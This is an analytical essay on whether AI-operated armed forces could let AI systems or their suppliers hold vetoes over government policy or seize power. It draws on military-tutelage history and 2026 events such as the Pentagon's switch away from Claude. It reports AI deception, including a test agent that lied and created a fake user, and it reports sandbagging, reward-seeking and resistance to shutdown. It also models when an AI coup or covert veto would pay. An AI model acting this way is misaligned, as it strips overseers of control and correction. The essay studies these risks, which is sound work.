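Armies have long depended on technology such as satellite navigation and jet engines, yet governments still decide where they fight. Sceptics can cite the Claude episode as evidence that AI is no different. The department changed suppliers during a war, and Michael claimed that Maven's users preferred the newer ChatGPT models, though he was defending his own department's decision.

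Several conditions made replacing Claude manageable. Rival companies had models of similar quality, and Claude summarised information and did not fire weapons. It also kept working while its replacements came in, so the department had few months without a working system (T in the condition above). Amodei said it was a priority that American forces should not be "deprived of important tools in the middle of major combat operations". A less cooperative supplier could have made the change much harder.

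President Donald Trump's national security memorandum of 5 June tries to secure these conditions in advance. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), it directs agencies to ensure that nobody can disable, degrade or modify an AI system that American forces depend on without prior approval. It also blames the previous administration for "dangerous single-vendor dependencies". The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* notes that the Pentagon had already signed classified deals with Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* says the aim is to have enough rival suppliers that none becomes a choke point.

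Having rival AI suppliers helps a government less if they all want the same terms. OpenAI took over Anthropic's role on the classified networks within hours of the blacklisting and at first accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility. After its staff and the public protested, it added limits on surveillance like those Anthropic had wanted.

The comparison with older technology is also imperfect, because a navigation satellite shows a commander where a ship is but does not advise on whether to attack it. Even equipment that offers no advice can give its supplier a veto, as Ukraine learned in 2022 when Elon Musk refused to extend Starlink satellite coverage for an attack on the Russian fleet in Crimea. A supplier of planning AI might influence far more decisions, and less visibly.

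The Pentagon replaced one AI model with others and went on using AI. This supports the sceptics' view that governments can change suppliers, but it does not contradict the argument by Hendrycks and colleagues that giving up AI would be difficult. The Pentagon also replaced only the model and kept Palantir's Maven, the platform that organises the data and the work around it.

### Five criteria for six areas

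How easily a government could redirect AI depends on the area. Five features make it harder:

- **Speed:** decisions come faster than people can review them
- **Secrecy:** legislators, judges and outside experts cannot check the results
- **Lost skill:** people forget how to do the work
- **Interruption:** even a short pause does serious harm
- **No substitute:** few other suppliers could take over

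The table scores each feature from 0 (weak) to 2 (strong) for forces in which AI does most of the work. The scores are rough judgements, informed by evidence from 2026 where available.

| Area | Speed | Secrecy | Lost skill | Interruption | No substitute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air and missile defence | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Cyber defence | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Target selection | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
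| Intelligence assessment | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Logistics and procurement | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Internal surveillance | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The totals are only a guide, because a single low score may give the government a way to take back control. For instance, if stopping a system does no harm, it matters much less that nobody else could run it.

**Air and missile defence** scores high because a short-range ballistic missile can arrive within minutes. Crews deferred to machines in this area long before language models existed. In 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy jet after the system mistook them for missiles. The software must fit particular radars and interceptors, so a ministry could not change suppliers as quickly as it could switch chatbots. The results are at least partly visible, since people can see whether a missile got through.

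**Cyber defence** is just as fast and more secret. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* explains that Anthropic and the government first tried to restrict access to Mythos, but that other companies, including some in China, had similar capabilities or soon would. A ministry that gave up such tools would face attackers who still had them. As these capabilities spread, ministries also have more possible suppliers, so the area gets a 1 for substitutes despite the exception at the National Security Agency.

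**Target selection** can often wait for human review, as the arithmetic above suggests. It is fast largely because of a decision to strike as many targets as possible. A government could reverse that decision by hiring reviewers and accepting fewer strikes, provided enough officers still knew how to build a target file from the original intelligence. However, some targets move, which leaves little time for checking.

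**Intelligence assessment** is the area where dependence on AI might weaken a government most, because ministers learn about all the other areas through it. A government can easily replace the model, as the Pentagon showed, but not the analysts, since someone who has only ever read summaries may be unable to tell when one is wrong. Kahn, who studies people's tendency to delegate too much to machines, worried that users would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made new ones.

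In an experiment published in 2024, Kahn and Michael Horowitz asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to make identification decisions with the help of an AI system or a human analyst. People with almost no experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly, those with a little experience were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most experienced. The participants were members of the public, so officials who are accountable for their advice may behave differently.

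**Logistics and procurement** are slower and easier to inspect, since a commander can tell whether ammunition has arrived. Stocks also give a ministry time to recover from a failure. But planning staff are an obvious place to cut costs once software does their work, and a ministry that lets AI choose its suppliers may end up relying on a system's advice about whether to replace the company that made it.

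**Internal surveillance** has a low total because a democracy could pause most of it without immediate danger. A pause would be much riskier for a government that fears its own citizens. In a democracy, the main problem is secrecy. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy campaign group EPIC, objects that Trump's memorandum tells agencies very little about how to protect Americans' rights.

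### Areas that armies have usually reserved

Armies have fought hardest for control of their own promotions and money, and for immunity from prosecution. The table includes none of these because officers wanted them for themselves, whereas a government might come to depend on AI in missile defence, regardless of what anyone wanted, if people react too slowly to do the job.

Elected politicians rarely want to decide which incoming missile to shoot down, so individual interceptions would hardly count as a reserved domain, but the rules for firing would, because they determine how much risk the country accepts of hitting civilian aircraft or starting a war.

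Intelligence and internal security appear on both lists. Chile's 1990 statute gave officers sole control of military intelligence, and three Pakistani prime ministers quarrelled with the army over who should run the ISI. Kim Young-sam regained control of South Korea's army by replacing its commanders. A government that depended on AI would lack the nearest equivalent to this power over promotions if it could not choose which models to adopt, update and retire.

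### Money and computing power outside the budget

Chile's army had copper revenue and Egypt's army owned companies, so neither country's parliament could discipline its army simply by cutting the budget. A government has a similar problem with an AI company that supplies its armed forces but earns most of its income from other customers. Anthropic, for example, could refuse the Pentagon's terms and lose the contract partly because it had plenty of other business.

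Anthropic's independent income let it refuse the government's terms, and the government's reaction suggests that it understood this. Hegseth first announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, which would have threatened the company's civilian income too. The Pentagon later limited the ban to work on defence contracts. Even so, Anthropic lost its place in the armed forces, and it says the designation cost it billions of dollars.

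AI systems might one day hold their own resources. In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025) discusses research on AI agents that run on blockchains, shared digital ledgers that no single organisation controls. These agents can move money and computing power without a human owner approving each transaction. Veitch argues that the agents become harder for states to regulate as they become more independent, and that AI of all kinds becomes harder to withdraw as governments build it into their basic functions.

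If a military system could pay for its own computing power, a legislature could no longer stop it by refusing funds. The evidence from 2026 doesn't show any military system with this ability. Veitch's claim that such agents are beyond the law's reach is probably too strong, because their computers have physical locations and the people who maintain them can go to prison. The more immediate risk is that officials or companies use a system's accounts to keep a programme running after elected politicians have cut its funding, much as armies have used secret funds.

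### From delegation to imposition

By Valenzuela's test, most of the six areas would begin as delegation. A government would choose to automate missile defence or supply planning, and a later one could in principle reverse the choice. Target selection and intelligence assessment are less clearly delegated, because secrecy may keep the legislature from knowing what it has agreed to. Internal surveillance carries the greatest risk of imposition despite its low score, because whoever controls it could use the information it collects about politicians, judges and journalists to threaten them.

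Anthropic's limits on Claude were not a reserved domain in this sense, because the department had accepted the company's terms without any threat and was free to leave when the company refused to change them. This is true whether one welcomes the limits as a protection for citizens or resents a company's influence over the armed forces. For some weeks in the spring of 2026, however, the department was using a model in a war after rejecting the model's restrictions, and it could not yet replace the model. To that small extent, the uses the company barred were a de facto reserved area.

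Anthropic would have turned a delegated role into an imposed one if it had told the Pentagon in March that Claude would stop working unless Hegseth withdrew his order. The threat would have been credible because the Pentagon could not begin replacing Claude for a month. The company instead offered a smooth transition, and by October the department no longer depended on it. In missile defence, where a replacement might take years to build and test, a supplier could keep such leverage much longer. It might never have to threaten anyone, because ministers who understood the danger could censor themselves, as Cizre suspected the civilians on Turkey's National Security Council did. Ministers might also censor themselves if they came to believe that an AI system with its own aims might refuse to work.

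## Would AI-operated forces entrench vetoes or seize government?

A minister who drops a policy because an AI system might refuse to work has in effect given a veto to whoever controls the system. That controller may be content with a veto or may want the whole government. Published accounts of AI risk rarely address this choice. Most describe a sudden takeover, and the main alternative is a slow loss of human influence that nobody plans. A reserved domain differs from both because it is deliberate but leaves the elected government in office. Still, each account makes assumptions about motive, strength and timing, and the same three factors determine whether a veto would be enough for the controller.

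### Sudden takeover and slow damage

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, typically a takeover by a system far more capable than people. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms weaken political and economic institutions for years, until the institutions collapse under a shock that healthier ones would have survived. A coup is decisive in this sense, while reserved domains do slower damage, from which Chile eventually recovered.

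In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI on human feedback, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen facing the American military. He put the risk at about 50 percent if development continues as fast as possible. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. These are one researcher's judgements, and he did not derive them from a formal model.

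*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises a takeover scenario from Christiano in which the armed forces have little part. AI agents inside a leading company gain control of it, copy themselves out, spread through internet-connected infrastructure and then overthrow the government. If events moved as fast as Christiano fears, AI systems would have no time to acquire vetoes through years of dependence on them. The comparison with military tutelage is therefore most useful if AI progress is slower than he fears, or if governments slow it down.

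### What training rewards

Whether an AI system would seek a veto depends on what it learned to pursue in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader (often another program) scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. The model may learn to do what its developers intended, or it may learn to work out what the grader will score highly. Its behaviour looks the same in both cases as long as the grader gives high scores to what the developers intended.

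*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate the two. The researchers trained copies of a model on invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that valued honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

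The experiments used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one training run. A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing, and 9 percent of the time when the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. Across a wider set of coding tests, later versions also sided more often with the grader against users and developers. Behaviour changed much less over the run when the conflict didn't involve the grader.

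These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the results do not describe the product OpenAI released. They also may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. The two training runs may have differed too much for a direct comparison.

*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because working out what the grader wants helps in every task, while a habit suited to one kind of task doesn't help in others. Developers would probably train a military system on many kinds of missions. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more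 common.

Training can also spread a trait that nobody rewards. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates a trait's spread to its correlation with reproductive success, using reward in place of reproduction. In a simple simulation, an unscored trait became more common when it was correlated with the quality being scored. But a trait that the model never displayed could not spread.

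Resistance to being switched off might spread this way in a military system, because a system that stays on completes more missions. This is an inference from the mechanism, and none of these experiments tested it.

### An interest, an ideology or neither

In Højmark and colleagues' results, a model favoured one party over the people it was supposed to serve, as officers do when they protect the army's interests. But the resemblance is limited, because Chile's officers wanted money, careers and immunity, and a system that pursues only its grader's approval has no use for these. A government that controlled the grader could direct such a system more easily than it could direct any general.

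Højmark and colleagues distinguish systems that seek approval for its own sake from systems that seek it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence later. A system that seeks approval as a means has no reason to keep pleasing a grader that can no longer affect it. Even a system that seeks approval for its own sake might, in an extreme case, try to take over the process that scores it. Both kinds would therefore gain most from a veto over their own testing and retraining. The nearest equivalent for officers is control over promotions and military education, which armies in several countries have defended.

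A guardian ideology would be more dangerous, because its holders claim to know better than the government what the country needs and think politicians need correcting. At least one developer tries to instil nearly the opposite view in its models. In its January 2026 constitution, used to train general-access Claude models, Anthropic tells Claude to put not undermining appropriate human oversight ahead of its other ethical commitments. Anthropic's stated reason is that training may have left the model with mistaken beliefs or flawed values.

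But under the same document, Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. The document compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude may decline openly but may not resist through deception or sabotage. Even so, if thousands of copies declined the same order, the government could not carry it out. Most people would welcome this veto during a coup, but less so if the systems misjudged a lawful order. Claude's constitution cannot settle every such case in advance, just as Turkey's Article 35 did not specify who decides that the republic is in danger.

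A written constitution is evidence of how a developer wants its models to behave, but not of how they actually behave. The developer may also train a specialised military model differently. Present systems show some signs of pursuing the wrong target, but nothing comparable to an officer corps' lasting shared interests or belief in a mission.

### Reworking the no-coup condition

If an AI system had aims that controlling a government would serve, the no-coup condition would apply to it as it does to an army. In the earlier example, a coup had a 60 percent chance of success (p), governing was worth 100 (V), a failed coup meant a loss of 80 (C), and civilians were certain to honour the reserved domains (q = 0). The table changes one of these invented numbers at a time.

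| Change | Expected value of a coup | What the domains must be worth if safe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 28 |
| The system can administer a country (V = 150) | 58 | 58 |
| Success is unlikely (p = 0.3) | −26 | 0 |
| The system expects retraining or replacement (q = 0.9) | 28 | 280 |
| The system has little to lose from failure (C = 20) | 52 | 52 |

Office is less attractive to an army because it governs poorly. An AI system that could run ministries well would require larger concessions to stay out of office. But if a coup would probably fail, the system would stay out without any concessions, even if it had much to gain from governing. Keeping a coup's chance of success low therefore protects a government better than offering concessions.

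The commitment problem is worst in the row for retraining. Officers worry that civilians will withdraw their privileges in a few years, while developers expect to modify or replace AI models routinely. If the system has a 90 percent chance of losing its domains, they would have to be worth 280, which is more than governing is worth. No government could offer that much. It could offer a veto over retraining, which would lower q and make smaller concessions sufficient, but it would then give up its simplest means of correcting the system.

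The risk of replacement also affects when a system would attempt a coup. Suppose an attempt has a 50 percent chance of success now, making it worth 50 − 40 = 10, and would have a 60 percent chance in a year, making waiting worth 28 if nobody replaces the system first. Waiting is better unless the risk of replacement during the year is above about 64 percent. A system facing rapid replacement might attempt a coup that would probably fail, because it would never get a better chance.

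The calculation assumes that the system weighs benefits and drawbacks as a single actor with stable aims. A model that only tries to satisfy its grader might place no value on governing.

### Why a system might settle for a veto

An AI system would run less risk by blocking individual policies than by trying to seize government. People would have every reason to switch it off if it attempted a takeover, but they might take its refusal to recommend one change in air-defence policy as sound advice. It could even block options without anyone noticing, by giving pessimistic forecasts for them. This would be more like a civil servant hiding alternatives from a minister than a general issuing an ultimatum, and it would be harder to confront because there would be no open threat.

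Armed forces also still need people. *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) argues that the American military is unlikely to hand over enough to AI to make a seizure possible. It has more than two million troops and about 750 overseas bases, and people operate most of its equipment, which is generally locked up and disconnected from the internet. Steckler, a former army company commander, was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms, and writes that AI agents could have disabled almost none of it even if they had controlled the internet and the power grid.

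Steckler adds that the military changes slowly. The Pentagon used eight-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. Today's drones mostly have human pilots and need crews to launch them.

This is a strong argument against a seizure in the next few years. It is weaker against a seizure by AI-operated forces, because by definition such forces have already replaced most of the people Steckler's argument relies on. The transition to such forces would still give a government years to notice what was happening. During those years an AI system would have to work through people, which favours a veto over a seizure.

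An incident in 2026 suggests what working through people might look like. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) relates Christiano's account of a test of Anthropic's Claude by the UK AI Security Institute. A Claude agent posted malicious code to a public software project to complete its task. When a human maintainer obstructed it, the agent lied about what it had done and created a false user to vouch for the request. The institute had run the test without the usual cyber safeguards and reported that no harm resulted.

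The agent tried to change the decision of the person in charge, not to take over the project. It was pursuing an assigned task, so this single case isn't evidence of a wish to influence government. But it shows that a current system can put social pressure on an official gatekeeper without a person telling it to.

A gradual approach also gives opponents no obvious moment to act, as in Brazil's stealth intervention. Software updates that each gave a system slightly more discretion could be even less visible, especially in classified work.

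### Why it might not stop there

The problems that keep many armies out of office might be smaller for AI systems. Copies of a single model would be less likely to quarrel over repression as Chilean officers did in 1973. They could also do much of the administrative work that juntas needed civil servants to do. Public anger would still matter, but Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that strikes and civil disobedience might fail against rulers who could replace the strikers with machines.

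A system with its own aims might also have less to fear from a foreign enemy than the generals in McMahon and Slantchev's model. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) expects every country's military to become wholly dependent on AI for protection against other countries' AI-run militaries. If the systems on both sides were badly misaligned, pursuing goals their makers did not intend, they might cooperate to disempower both governments even though their goals differed. The foreign threat would then no longer restrain them.

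Cotra takes this possibility from *AI 2027*, a published scenario, and no one has observed it between real military systems. Cooperation would also require each system to rely on the other not to exploit its country's weakness.

In McMahon and Slantchev's model, officers who stage coups know more than the ruler about the outside threat. An AI system that wrote a country's intelligence assessments would have this advantage permanently. It could persuade ministers to give it more weapons by exaggerating a danger.

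Vetoes may therefore be a step towards seizing government. A veto over procurement could keep out rival suppliers, and a veto over retraining could stop officials from correcting the system. Either would make a later coup more likely to succeed. Some of Brazil's generals similarly gained office under Bolsonaro before joining the plot to keep him in power.

An entrenched veto need not lead to a seizure of government. Chile's army kept its reserved domains for fifteen years and then lost them without a coup. If ministers recognise a veto as a veto, they can also act in time to prevent a seizure. The danger is greatest when an AI system gains power while still expecting to be replaced, because it is more likely to succeed and has a reason to act soon.

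### People who command through machines

A person who controlled AI-operated forces would have motives that are much easier to predict. Forethought starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers to obey them. Advanced AI could remove this limit in three ways:

- **Open loyalty:** leaders could replace staff with systems that obey them alone
- **Secret loyalty:** a developer could build systems that pass every test but serve one person when it matters
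- **Exclusive access:** a few people could keep the most capable systems for planning, hacking or weapons design to themselves

All three depend on AI more capable than the best human experts in the relevant fields. Researchers have shown that models can hide a trained-in goal until a particular signal appears, so secret loyalty has some experimental support. Nobody has shown that such a loyalty would survive the tests a military might run before deploying a system.

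In one of Forethought's scenarios, officials rush to deploy military robots during a crisis abroad. The robots must obey both the law and the head of state, but their training doesn't settle which to follow when they conflict. Article 142 of Brazil's constitution left a similar question open, and in 2022 the service commanders disagreed over whether to back Bolsonaro. Identical robots would probably resolve the conflict in the same way, so a president would have the support of either the whole force or none of it.

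Obedient machines also change the no-coup condition for a general. In the example, if they raise a coup's chance of success from 60 to 90 percent, its value rises from 28 to 90 − 8 = 82. The general would then want far larger concessions to stay out of government.

A head of government has little use for a veto, since the forces already answer to that office. The likelier danger is that such a leader would use the forces to escape control by courts, legislatures and elections. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (Torges, 2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 percent, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what the people in charge of it intend. Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic leader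 who joins forces with a leading AI company.

Torges attributes only about 8 percentage points to company leaders acting without a head of government, mainly because their own government could see the danger and stop them. The figures combine gut estimates with a simple model that also uses gut estimates, so the ranking matters more than the numbers.

An AI supplier depends on the existing economy and has little reason to overthrow a government that pays it and enforces its contracts. This dependence would do much less to stop it from exercising a veto. It could still use the state's reliance on its systems to influence procurement, regulation or the rules of war. A general without a monopoly on AI-operated forces would be in a similar position. For both, a veto is more plausible than a coup as long as somebody else could intervene.

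That condition might fail. Cotra notes that the leading companies are only months apart, so customers can treat their models as fairly interchangeable. If AI greatly accelerated AI research, a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap in capability. Security services could then defend against the leader's systems only by using those same systems, so they would all depend on one company. If that company had trained its systems to obey its chief executive, the state would in effect be run by double agents. The company could also refuse to sell its best systems and use them to develop its own weapons.

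Forethought warns that the human leaders of a coup could be using secretly misaligned AI systems that might later seize power from them. By then, the leaders would already have removed the institutions most able to resist.

### Dependence that nobody planned

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that a government could permanently lose control by depending on AI, even if nobody tries to seize power. Economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work and thought. Replacing people with AI would remove that need and weaken people's influence as voters and consumers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits, for instance, would have less reason to represent its citizens.

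The argument applies directly to armies. A government that needs soldiers must give orders that most of them will accept, and it has some reason to care about their families. AI-operated forces remove both that limit and that reason, so civilians could regain full legal control of the military and still lose an informal protection that conscripts and officers had provided.

Kulveit and colleagues also explain how skills might disappear before AI replaces anyone. People stop training for work they expect machines to take over, and employers stop paying for the training. A defence ministry could therefore run short of human planners several years before its AI systems were ready, and adopt the systems early to fill the gap. Competition would add to the pressure to adopt early, as Hendrycks and colleagues argue.

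But armies do not respond to competition as firms do. An army may fight no major war for decades, so nothing forces it to adopt a better method quickly, as Steckler's floppy disks suggest. The argument is stronger for countries already at war.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case that people will keep control of AI. They separate a system's capability from its power, meaning the authority and access that people give it. Capability may rise quickly while institutions take decades to change how they work. They expect people to control AI during that time much as engineers control other dangerous machinery, through auditing, monitoring, limited permissions and fail-safes, none of which require the system to have good values.

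Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about adoption, so the very fast advance in AI capabilities since they wrote does not refute it. The Pentagon's switch away from Claude supports their argument somewhat, since officials kept the authority to choose another model and used it. However, Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis because of its secrecy and distinctive pressures. Secrecy makes outside audits difficult, and war gives commanders a reason to remove fail-safes that slow them down.

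On present evidence, unintended dependence is the most plausible way for AI to put a policy beyond an elected government's control, because it requires neither a hostile system nor an ambitious person. It is also the easiest to reverse at first, because nobody is yet defending the result.

### Copies, edits and replacements

AI systems differ most from armies in what holds them together. Officers train together, serve for decades, depend on one another for promotion and remember how civilians have treated them. If a government or a supplier it trusts controls an AI model's files, the government can copy the model, test the copy in a thousand staged crises and restore the version from before a dispute, none of which it can do with a general.

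Copies of a model with the same instructions and information will usually make the same choice, so they may not need to conspire or be assured that others will join. But investigators who find a fault in one copy know that the rest probably share it, and one update can correct them all. An army purge takes years and may promote new plotters, as in Turkey.

Testing provides limited evidence of a model's views. Højmark and colleagues found models that recognised a question about graders and users as a test and gave the answer they inferred the testers wanted. Højmark and colleagues also cite an Anthropic report on a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to a task's correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. Generals can also conceal their views from ministers, but ministers do not usually rely on tests to discover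 them.

AI models are replaced often, which may be the strongest reason to doubt that they would behave like armies. Chile's commanders knew that the army would still exist in twenty years and that their successors would benefit from its privileges. A model may be in service for only months. Unless it values what later models will do, it gains little from a veto its successor would inherit. It would then have less reason to build up reserved domains slowly and, if it had dangerous aims, more reason to act at once.

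An AI model might care about its successor if both had the same aims. Developers often use existing models to help train new ones, which could pass on the older models' aims. Forethought describes a deliberate case, in which a chief executive orders one generation of systems to make the next secretly loyal. Without shared aims, each replacement would interrupt what the previous model was trying to achieve, and no group of systems would last long enough to bargain as an army does.

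The command that runs the AI systems, the contractor that maintains them and the officials who built careers on them could outlast many versions of the software. They would have budgets and jobs to protect, and could tell ministers that only they understood how the machines worked. Even if the models never came to share an interest, these people might, and as a group they would resemble the armies of Chile and Turkey far more closely than the models would.

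## How a government could take back a policy area run by AI

To take a policy area back from AI, a government would have to deal with both the systems and the officials and contractors who run them. It could dismiss the officials and cancel the contracts, much as earlier governments retired military officers. The systems would be easier to remove than officers, since a ministry can withdraw a model without a trial, a pension or an amnesty. But the government may then have nobody who can do the model's work, whereas officers who lose a veto still know how to fight and can serve under new orders.

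### Money and computing power

Chile's Congress gained a say over arms spending by moving the copper revenue that funded it into the annual budget. A legislature could similarly vote each year on how much computing power military AI may use, and bar the military commands that run it from holding their own accounts. Soldiers who miss a month's pay still have their rifles, but a cut to military AI would take effect faster because a model stops at once without chips and electricity.

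For the same reason, the threat is hard to use. Nobody would believe that a legislature would cut off its own air defence unless trained crews or a second system could take over. The legislature would have to fund these backups every year, including the many years in which they seemed wasteful.

A government can also give a supplier a legal order. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two new models, which ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) names as Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company disabled both worldwide and called the order disproportionate (Stanciuc, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, 2026). The order worked even though Anthropic had plenty of other income. But an allied government that relied on these models for its planning would have lost them because of a decision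 made in Washington.

### Civilian expertise

Portugal abolished its military council in a single constitutional revision, then needed about a decade to build a ministry that could run the armed forces. To take back control, a ministry that relies on AI would need planners, analysts and crews who still do part of the work by hand and can tell when the AI is wrong.

Keeping even a small staff of human planners would shorten the recovery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ministry needs 200 planners and that each planner can train two recruits a year, who can then train others. A ministry that had kept 25 planners would have 75 after one year and 225 after two, while one that had kept 3 would need four years to reach 200. A ministry with no planners left might have to ask the AI system to train its human replacements.

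### Competing suppliers

Kim Young-sam could dismiss a faction of South Korean officers because others were ready to take their posts. Rival AI suppliers give a ministry similar freedom to replace the one it uses, and a US court has left that freedom intact. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Weinger, 2026) reports that a federal judge struck down the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic on 27 August 2026. According to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026), Judge Rita Lin objected to punishing the company beyond the disputed contract but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

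A month later the federal appeals court upheld Claude's exclusion under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The supply-chain risk label more often goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, 2026). The department could change suppliers under either ruling.

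The law cannot ensure that a replacement is better. Rival companies train their models on much of the same text and by similar methods, so the models may share faults. If two systems each miss one threat in ten and their faults are unrelated, both will miss about one threat in a hundred, but if their faults are identical, both will miss the same one in ten. A ministry therefore needs suppliers whose systems make different mistakes, and it would have to test the systems on the same past cases to identify them.

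### Time-limited authority

Chile's appointed senators lost their influence partly because their terms ran out. A legislature could likewise give AI authority over a policy area for four years, after which that authority would lapse unless the legislature renewed it. Opponents would then only have to block a renewal, whereas President Aylwin had to find votes in Congress for every change he wanted.

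Renewal would become a formality if the country could not manage without the system. To prevent this, the law could require the ministry to run the area without the system for a trial period before each renewal vote. An end date could also prompt a system with its own aims to act before it lost its position.

### Outside inspection

Chile's comptroller general audits the funds that replaced the copper levy. Unlike an army's auditors, inspectors of an AI system could rerun last year's decisions with one fact changed and see whether the advice changed too. Secrecy would limit who could do this, and a model might detect that it was being tested.

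The inspectors' independence also depends on who employs them. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a White House body called the SI Force has given leading AI developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Auditors whom a developer chooses and pays are less free to report bad news than auditors who answer to a legislature.

### Exit guarantees

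An exit guarantee is a government's promise about how it will treat those who give up power after they do so. Indonesia's army gave up its seats in parliament but kept its immunity. The officials and contractors around an AI system would probably need only other posts and compensation for a cancelled contract. A promise to the system itself matters only if retirement would frustrate its aims.

There is limited evidence that an AI system might resist being replaced. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) describes fictional test scenarios in which Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially by a model with different values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but it took harmful actions to avoid being shut down when the scenario left it no other option. A deployed military system might behave differently.

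A guarantee can be added to the no-coup condition. In the earlier example, a coup was worth 28 to an AI system with a 90 percent chance of losing its reserved domains. Let g be the value of what the system receives if the government replaces it peacefully. It then stays out of government if

(1 − q)d + qg ≥ pV − (1 − p)C

If the domains are worth 100, the left side is 10 + 0.9g, and a guarantee worth 20 is enough. If the system estimates only a 50% chance that people will keep the promise, the guarantee must be worth 40. A modest promise could therefore work where no feasible concession would, provided the system believed it.

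### Promises to AI systems

Anthropic has already made some promises of this kind. In November 2025 it promised to preserve the weights of its models, the numbers set by training that determine how a model behaves. This covers every publicly released model and every model in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic also said that when it retires a model, it would interview the model about its development and use and record its preferences, but it did not promise to act on them.

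Anthropic did more for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. Paying users can still use the model, and Anthropic gave it a place to publish weekly essays for at least three months, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic has not committed to doing the same for other models.

Preserving a model's weights is cheap and makes retirement reversible, which would help a government that wanted an older version back. But the promise to preserve weights does not seem to cover a model built solely for a defence ministry. A system whose goal was to influence events would also gain little from being stored.

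Some critics want developers to treat retiring models better. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, Fiora Starlight (2026) argues that many older Claude models are strongly averse to retirement. Newer ones are less averse, and Starlight suspects this may be because they have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic.

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes that developers pay schemers, which are AI systems that secretly work against their developers in pursuit of their own goals. In return, the systems would reveal those goals, stop sabotaging safety research and help make later systems safe. The proposal is for systems that have at most a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future and can expect more capable models to replace them. A system with a good chance of taking over might ignore the offer.

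AI systems cannot enforce contracts in court, so the developer would pay a foundation whose trustees represented the system's interests. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people could check whether the system had kept its side of the deal.

The system would also have to believe the offer, although researchers routinely test models on invented situations. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden suggests three remedies:

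- Developers would never deceive models about deals
- They would reserve an agreed phrase for messages that are always honest
- They would compensate models that harmed their own interests by helping people

Finnveden accepts that compensation must have a limit. If a system gave up an 80 percent chance of taking over the world, no company could give it anything close to 80 percent of all future resources.

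*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favours deals that people can complete and verify soon, since these would require less trust. A ministry could apply this to a handover by releasing part of the payment at each stage.

### Legal rights for AI

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving advanced AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and bring lawsuits. It begins with a model in which people and an AI system with different goals each decide whether to attack the other. If neither attacks, each side gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Attacking is better for each side whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if neither had.

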